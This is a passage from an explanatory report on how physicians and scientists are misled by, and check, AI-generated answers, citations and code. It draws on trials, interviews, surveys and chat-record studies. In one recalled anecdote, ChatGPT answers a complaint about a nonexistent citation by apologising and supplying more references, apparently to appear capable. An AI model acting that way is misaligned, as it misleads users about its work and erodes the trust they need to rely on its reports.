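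Errors also mislead physicians who have training in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower.

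AI-Rx presents this as harm from exposure to AI, but both groups had access to it. The trial therefore measures how much the errors hurt performance, not how either group would have done without AI. It also did not vary the source display, while the dermatology study varied neither the errors nor the quality of the sources.

Explanations do not reliably prevent AI advice from misleading experts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and scans. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

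| Format | First diagnosis right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses with sound and unsound explanations. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, and radiologists who saw it were about as likely to share a wrong diagnosis as those who saw little explanation. The list of alternatives did worst on this measure, although one might expect it to make people reconsider.

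Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably came from its more accurate advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant benefit, but it still did best in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether the advice was right. The last column is also uncertain, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and radiologists may sometimes have made the same mistake without its help.

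### How much expertise protects

Experience helps experts most when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the full results of the mammogram experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 images after 'suggestions' were provided by what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the AI, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
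|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still rated most of the images incorrectly. Real systems may be less misleading than this one, which was designed to win people's confidence before it failed. But the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

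Other figures for how often wrong AI advice misleads experts are much lower, mainly because researchers calculate them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But that total includes all the assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgment. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned a right answer because of wrong AI advice in 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%, but this was 35% of the 48 decisions where it could have happened.

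The tissue experiment also tested time pressure, which many of the NASA researchers had complained about. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. Counting accepted errors would miss this effect, which could matter to a scientist copying a number into a calculation.

Expertise probably protects people best when they can form their own answer before they see the AI's, as a radiologist can by examining the scan or a dermatologist by weighing the symptoms. The NASA researchers could not do this for papers they had not read, and those with more years of experience did not reliably edit the drafts more. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which would make comparisons across unfamiliar papers especially risky.

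Scientists may be able to spot some errors in an assistant's answers from their own knowledge, but they need the source to catch others. An astronomer may notice that a bias figure is implausibly large or that two studies used incompatible samples. However senior she is, she is much less likely to remember whether a paper reports a scatter of 0.021 or 0.024, so she needs the relevant passage to check. Researchers could test this by giving the same scientists right and wrong answers from inside and outside their specialities, with and without the passages needed to check them.

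## How scientists check AI answers in their own work

In experiments, researchers choose the AI answers and often steer participants towards the sources, whereas scientists doing their own work decide whether to check. Observation, interviews, surveys and chat records suggest that most scientists are wary of AI and do check its answers, but usually with quick, informal methods that catch some errors much better than others. These studies rarely assess whether the answers are correct, so most don't show how many errors the checks catch.

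### Researchers thinking aloud

Gautam and Choi (2026) report the most direct observations in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*. Fifteen researchers thought aloud as they explored the literature with AI in video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. They started from a paper close to their own field and tried an AI tool of their choice. They then used Research Rabbit, which suggests related papers from citation links, to find a few directions for a literature review. Finally, they pursued one of these directions using Elicit, which finds and summarises papers.

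| What researchers said or did | Number, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Used some strategy to cope with unclear sourcing, such as going by authors' names | 15 |
| Had to keep rebuilding their trust by checking | 11 |
| Kept AI to low-stakes tasks | 10 |
| Could not tell where material came from or why the AI chose it | 9 |
| Repeatedly checked details by hand | 8 |
| Found that a confident tone hid uncertainty | 7 |
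| Said that writing detailed prompts cost them extra time and effort | 3 |

These numbers show how many people raised each theme, and others might have agreed if asked. The eight who did not mention the confident tone may have noticed it too.

The confident tone bothered people because it didn't show them which statements to check. One person had given up on AI tools after getting too many confident but poorly grounded replies, and complained that "the platform always gives you an answer". In experiments, hedged wording made people more cautious, but with a realistic uncertainty signal it made them miss right answers more often than it helped them avoid wrong ones.

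Participants also had trouble when a tool did not show how it found papers. A participant in library sciences did not know how many databases the tool searched, so could not report the search properly in a study. Researchers writing systematic reviews have to state where they searched, so they may be unable to use a search like this even if it finds every relevant paper. Another participant could not work out how the tool decided which papers to add, which makes it hard to know whether a missing paper is irrelevant or was overlooked.

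The eight participants who checked by hand went over names, publication years and citations, often more than once. This catches invented references and wrong bibliographic details. But in recent audits, the more common problem was a real source that did not support the claim, which a reader can miss even after confirming every author and date. One participant had seen ChatGPT give citations that were probably real but had "no connection" to the topic. Another preferred to read the abstract first, which is a better check, although abstracts often leave out the number being checked.

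Most of the 15 participants were doctoral students, whom Gautam and Choi recruited through mailing lists, personal contacts, online channels and conference posters. Many had learned to review literature before AI tools were widely available, so newer students may have less experience of doing it without AI. The participants also knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. Some of their most vivid complaints were about past experiences with ChatGPT.

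### Why a familiar author is a weak test

Several participants described how they judge material when they cannot see how the AI found it. A doctoral student in the history of industrial labour recognised some authors as "key figures in this research area". When participants did not know the authors, they relied more on methods, citation counts, relevance and where the paper appeared.

These are sensible ways to pick papers from a list, which is what Research Rabbit provides. They work less well for an AI-written answer, because scientists can't tell from an author's reputation whether the AI reported the paper correctly.

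Suppose papers by well-known authors give the right figure 95% of the time, and papers by unknown authors 85% of the time. Seo and colleagues found that about 30% of citations misreported their source, so suppose the assistant reports a paper correctly 70% of the time, and that a misreported figure is always wrong. Then

P(answer right, well-known author) = 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 67%

P(answer right, unknown author) = 0.85 × 0.7 ≈ 60%

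Recognising the name adds about seven percentage points. If the astronomer instead opens the paper and finds that the assistant reported it correctly, the chance rises to 95% for the well-known author and 85% for the unknown one. She should therefore have more confidence in a paper she has checked by an unknown author than in an unchecked paper by a well-known one.

Judging the quality of the research also doesn't show whether an AI has described it accurately. For example, one participant compared the number of data points and the error bars in some plots with those from earlier projects, which is a reasonable way to assess the plots but not an AI's description of them.

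Knowing the names is more useful for spotting omissions. If an answer about redshift models leaves out the group that built the leading one, an astronomer who knows the field will realise that the search missed something, but a newcomer won't. An associate professor in the study worried that students "would never know the applicability of information".

### Keeping AI to low-stakes tasks

Ten of the 15 researchers tried to limit the harm from errors by using AI only where mistakes would matter little. But people can misjudge the stakes. One participant described using ChatGPT, and sometimes Perplexity, for background reading, a general overview of the literature "or finding a research gap".

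A mistake about a research gap can waste a lot of a scientist's time. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI has missed a paper that already answers the question, and the scientist would work for 80 hours before finding it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 80 = 4 hours. Spending an hour searching another database is then worthwhile if the search would find a missed paper at least a quarter of the time. Early exploration determines what the scientist works on next, even though it feels low-stakes because nothing from it goes straight into a publication.

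Some people outside science also say they adjust their trust to the stakes. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people online about ChatGPT and similar systems. Nearly all were in Germany, Switzerland or Austria; about a quarter were students, and most of the rest had jobs. Of the 187 who used such systems, about 11% described deliberately varying their trust with the situation. One reported trusting the information "100%" if it was all right to be wrong, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct.

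That answer confuses how accurate ChatGPT is with how much a mistake matters. Mistakes matter more when a user needs the right answer, but they don't become more likely, so it makes sense to check more while keeping the same estimate of how often the system errs. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, meaning plausible but false output, lead people to calibrate their trust to the context. Their survey shows that some people vary their caution, but to show calibration, they would have needed to know how accurate the AI was on the tasks people had in mind.

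Of the survey's respondents, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust in the systems, 20% trusted them slightly less and 31% much less. Unchanged trust could reflect complacency, but it could equally come from someone who was "very skeptical from the beginning". Some respondents lost trust while taking the survey, after seeing an example of a hallucination.

Among those who had noticed hallucinations in their own use, 58% said they recognized them by poor content. People who rely on this method miss errors in answers that otherwise look good, and they cannot know how many. Illingworth noticed the invented 27% figure only because he had written the paper.

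Ryser and colleagues recruited volunteers through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their results are better read as a range of attitudes than as estimates of how common each one is. They suggest that the sample's size and variety make the results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, but a volunteer sample cannot establish that, however large it is. The survey also took place in December 2024 and January 2025, when AI models were considerably weaker.

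### What scientists want besides a right answer

Scientists can also have good reasons to turn down an answer that they believe is correct. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Ai2 is a research institute that develops its own AI tools for science. It asked about agents, which can use software and carry out research tasks with some independence, and identified five dimensions of trust. Roughly, they correspond to these questions:

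- Validation: can researchers confirm the result?
- Privacy: does the system protect sensitive information?
- Objectivity: can researchers recognise bias, such as a search that finds only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis?
- Accountability: who has to verify the findings and stand behind them?
- Transparency: can researchers see how the system reached its answer?

Validation and objectivity bear most directly on whether an answer is right, but the others can matter even when it is. An astronomer who will not upload an unpublished galaxy catalogue may miss a correct answer, but calling this underreliance would be odd. Two of Gautam and Choi's participants had similar concerns about what companies do with their data, and one feared that prompts could leak a research question. Better citations would not address these concerns, and a general trust questionnaire would not distinguish them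 from doubts about accuracy.

Several of the scientists told Ai2 that they check AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle inaccuracies in confident answers and about what the system had left out. Ai2 proposes testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence in a literature review, which would address the main weakness of audits that check only the citations in an answer.

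Ai2 found its interviewees through a network of researchers from an earlier survey, so they were willing to talk to an AI developer more than once. Their answers should help identify scientists' concerns but shouldn't be used to estimate how often scientists in general check AI answers.

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote a scientific assessment with an AI assistant. Afterwards, 69% reported partial trust in AI, 31% reported no trust and nobody reported full trust. (The percentages imply that 13 people answered.) Yet all of them, including those who reported no trust, thought the AI had made the work at least twice as fast.

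Participants added most of the final report's content and references, which fits their stated caution. But adding material doesn't check what is already there, so an incorrect range in the AI's draft could survive. Participants did report that the AI had trouble combining numerical ranges from several sources. Of the participants, 31% agreed that the first draft had anchored their thinking, 23% disagreed and 46% were neutral. People can't easily judge this about themselves, because they never see the report they would have written from scratch.

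### What chat records can show

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed chat records, which do not depend on people's memories. The records covered over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. On average, scientists followed up on the AI's output after about one request in three. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

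A follow-up here means asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. This covers more than verification, since a request to shorten a paragraph would also count. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, gives follow-up rates of 38% for writing and communication and 34% each for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. Writing had the highest rate of any activity, which suggests that many follow-ups were about wording.

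The category also covers only messages typed to ChatGPT, so it misses checks such as opening a cited paper, looking up a number in a database or asking a colleague. The follow-up rate is therefore a poor measure of how much scientists check. Suppose a scientist makes 100 requests and follows up on 33, and 15 of those follow-ups are real checks. Her chat record would be the same whether she also checked 5 of the other answers against papers, for a total of 20, or 50, for a total of 65.

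Asking a model to check its own answer is a fairly weak test, because it may repeat its mistake or change a correct answer. One of Gautam and Choi's participants recalled telling ChatGPT that a citation did not exist. ChatGPT apologised and produced more references, which the participant saw as a way for it to appear capable.

The higher follow-up rate for requests that need expertise has at least two possible explanations. Scientists may be checking more carefully where they expect errors, which would be good practice, or ChatGPT's first attempts at difficult requests may be worse and need more correction. Similarly, if follow-ups became rarer over time, the cause could be better answers or less attention, as with the Dutch finance staff who almost stopped editing.

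OpenAI also surveyed 251 of the participants. The most common difficulty, mentioned by 45.4%, was the time needed to check and correct output. The rest may have found checking quick or worth the time, or may have done little of it.

The same people estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI for the same quality, and 2.8 times as fast when developing research software. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) summarises outside reactions collected by *Nature*. In one of these, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the estimates, arguing that people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. The earlier trial in which programmers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time is a reason to take this objection seriously. However, that trial used early-2025 tools, which are too old to show that today's scientists are wrong about being faster.

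*Nature*'s critics also pointed out that nobody could verify the classifications by hand. Software sorted the messages to protect privacy, and the research team saw only the resulting categories. If the software confused requests for checks with requests for revisions, the error would be hard to catch.

The sample is also a limitation, because all 1,819 scientists belonged to a programme that gives academics free access to advanced versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and planned to fill the first 10,000 places by lottery, according to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). A lottery makes the winners resemble the other applicants, but not necessarily scientists who never applied, who may trust AI less or have less use for it.

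OpenAI has an interest in the results. Shan works there, Chatterji holds posts there and at Duke University, and Liao is a paid contractor from the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, the web page announcing the report, presents the follow-ups under the heading "Scientists stay involved even after delegating tasks to ChatGPT". That heading fairly describes a third of requests. For the other two thirds, the records don't show whether the scientist verified the answer elsewhere or simply used it.

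Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) have a similar conflict of interest, as most of them work at Google. In *AI in Science*, they analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week. They also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues interpret this to mean that AI speeds up the early stages of research and shifts the bottleneck to testing and confirmation.

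That is plausible, and it agrees with OpenAI's survey. It is also somewhat inconvenient for a company that sells AI, which makes it more credible than the time savings. But demand for verification measures how much checking scientists feel they need. They could report a great need for checking and still miss many errors, particularly if they are short of time. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions with Claude to study which tasks scientists bring to the model, how those tasks relate to its capabilities and how AI could speed up discovery.

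### How researchers check AI-written code

The most detailed study of how scientists check AI output is about code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) collected 527 written accounts from researchers who program, and could classify 506 of them. Each person described one recent task they had done with AI and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable.

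| How they judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation, published work or reference code | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran a test suite | 2.8% |
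| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |

About half of the accounts included only one method. Much of this checking could be missing from a chat record, because most of the common checks, such as running code on one's own computer or looking at a plot, need no further message to the AI. Only 2.8% of people mentioned asking the AI to explain itself.

Running code is a quick check, but it mainly catches code that crashes. Suppose an astronomer asks for a script that merges two galaxy catalogues, and the script silently drops every galaxy that appears in only one. If the dropped galaxies are mostly faint ones, for which a redshift model is least accurate, the model will look more accurate on the merged catalogue than it is. The script will still run without errors, and a plot of the results may look normal.

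Bayes' rule shows the difference between a weak check and a stronger one. Suppose 80% of AI-written scripts are right. Say that 98% of right scripts and 70% of wrong ones run without an error, and that when the astronomer compares the output with a result she already knows, 98% of right scripts and 20% of wrong ones match. Then

P(right, given that it runs) = (0.8 × 0.98) ÷ (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 85%

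P(right, given that it matches) = (0.8 × 0.98) ÷ (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 95%

The rates are invented, but comparing the output with a known result is the better check whenever fewer wrong scripts pass it. Scientists cannot always make this comparison because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, they often write code to explore data or simulate systems they cannot observe, so they do not know what the right result looks like. Even then, an astronomer could try the merging script on 20 galaxies she has already matched by hand.

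Evidence is mixed on whether inspecting AI output by eye helps people catch errors. O'Brien and colleagues cite one study in which inspecting data this way was a successful check and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results. In the first study, 22 professional analysts began by examining what the AI had done, then checked whether the data made sense once something looked wrong. If an error doesn't look wrong, analysts who work this way may not check whether the data make sense.

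O'Brien and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could evaluate the AI's output. These ratings were not reliably associated with the checking methods people reported, and were more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task without it. Less experienced programmers rated the AI above themselves for the task they had described, and more experienced ones did the opposite, but both groups checked in much the same ways.

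This finding suggests that "I can tell when it's wrong" is not good evidence of a careful check. Nobody tested the code, so it is unclear whether the confidence was misplaced. Running a script may be enough of a check when the task is changing the colours in a bar chart. The analysis also compared only the five most common methods, so it cannot show whether people who ran test suites or asked colleagues were more confident, or had better reason to be.

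### What people say and what they do

Respondents to the coding survey described both their general habits and a particular task they did with AI. About 29% said they regularly use unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program, and 34% said they regularly use code review. When they described the AI task, only 2.8% mentioned a test suite and 2.0% mentioned asking someone else to look.

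The gap may overstate the difference between habit and behaviour. Many of the tasks were small, and people may reserve formal tests for larger projects. Some may have run tests without mentioning them. O'Brien and colleagues also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite. That rule is reasonable but may have misclassified a few answers. Even so, scientists who report good habits in general may well not apply them to a script that an AI wrote in seconds.

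The wording of a question can make checking look more common than it is. O'Brien and colleagues asked people *how* they had decided that the output was acceptable, which assumes that they had done something to decide, and 470 of the 506 accounts (93%) described at least one way of evaluating it. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. Scientists may be more careful than other workers, but these figures do not show it.

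Their sample also left out the strongest sceptics, because respondents who had never tried AI tools for programming, or had given them up, went to a different part of the survey. The rest came through mailing lists and online communities for scientific programming, including a list at the University of Michigan, where O'Brien works. Almost all were in the United States, and about 40% were student research assistants. People in programming communities probably know more about testing than the average scientist who writes code, so formal tests may be even rarer outside those communities. Respondents gave their accounts in July and August 2025, before many scientists had agents that could write and run tests on their own.

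Stated distrust is also a poor guide to behaviour. Some of the climate scientists had no trust in AI but still found it useful. PaperTrail lowered the NASA researchers' trust without detectably changing how much of its text they kept. When scientists say they do not trust AI, they may mean that they check everything, that they use it only for minor tasks, or only that they know they are supposed to be careful. To find out which, an interviewer would have to ask about the last answer they used, and preferably look at it with them.

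### How often do scientists open the sources?

None of the studies described here reports how often scientists open the papers that an assistant cites, which would be the most useful figure for designing a source display. Gautam and Choi counted themes, Liao and colleagues counted messages, and O'Brien and colleagues studied code. The closest figure for scientists is the 8.9% of programmers who consulted documentation, published work or reference code, and most of them were not following a citation. In the online experiments with the public, people left most sources unchecked, but scientists have different reasons to check them.

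Companies that run research assistants could easily measure how often people open cited sources by counting clicks on citations. They would need to report both the share of citations opened and the share of answers with at least one citation opened, because the two can differ greatly. Suppose an answer has ten citations, three of which misreport their source, and an astronomer opens some at random.

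| Citations opened, of 10 | Chance of opening at least one bad citation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 92% |

A scientist who opens two citations in every answer has a click rate of only 20%, but has about an even chance of opening a bad citation in an answer like this one. If she notices the problem and then checks the rest, she could be well protected despite a fairly low click rate. Another scientist could have the same 20% rate by opening every citation in one answer out of five and none in the other four, where he would miss every error.

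Clicks on source links would still be an imperfect measure of checking. Some scientists will already know the paper or find it through their library, and others will open the link but read only the title. A more informative record would also include an independent judgment of whether the source supported the claim, and what the scientist did next. If scientists kept a claim equally often whether or not the source they had opened supported it, opening sources would not be helping them much.
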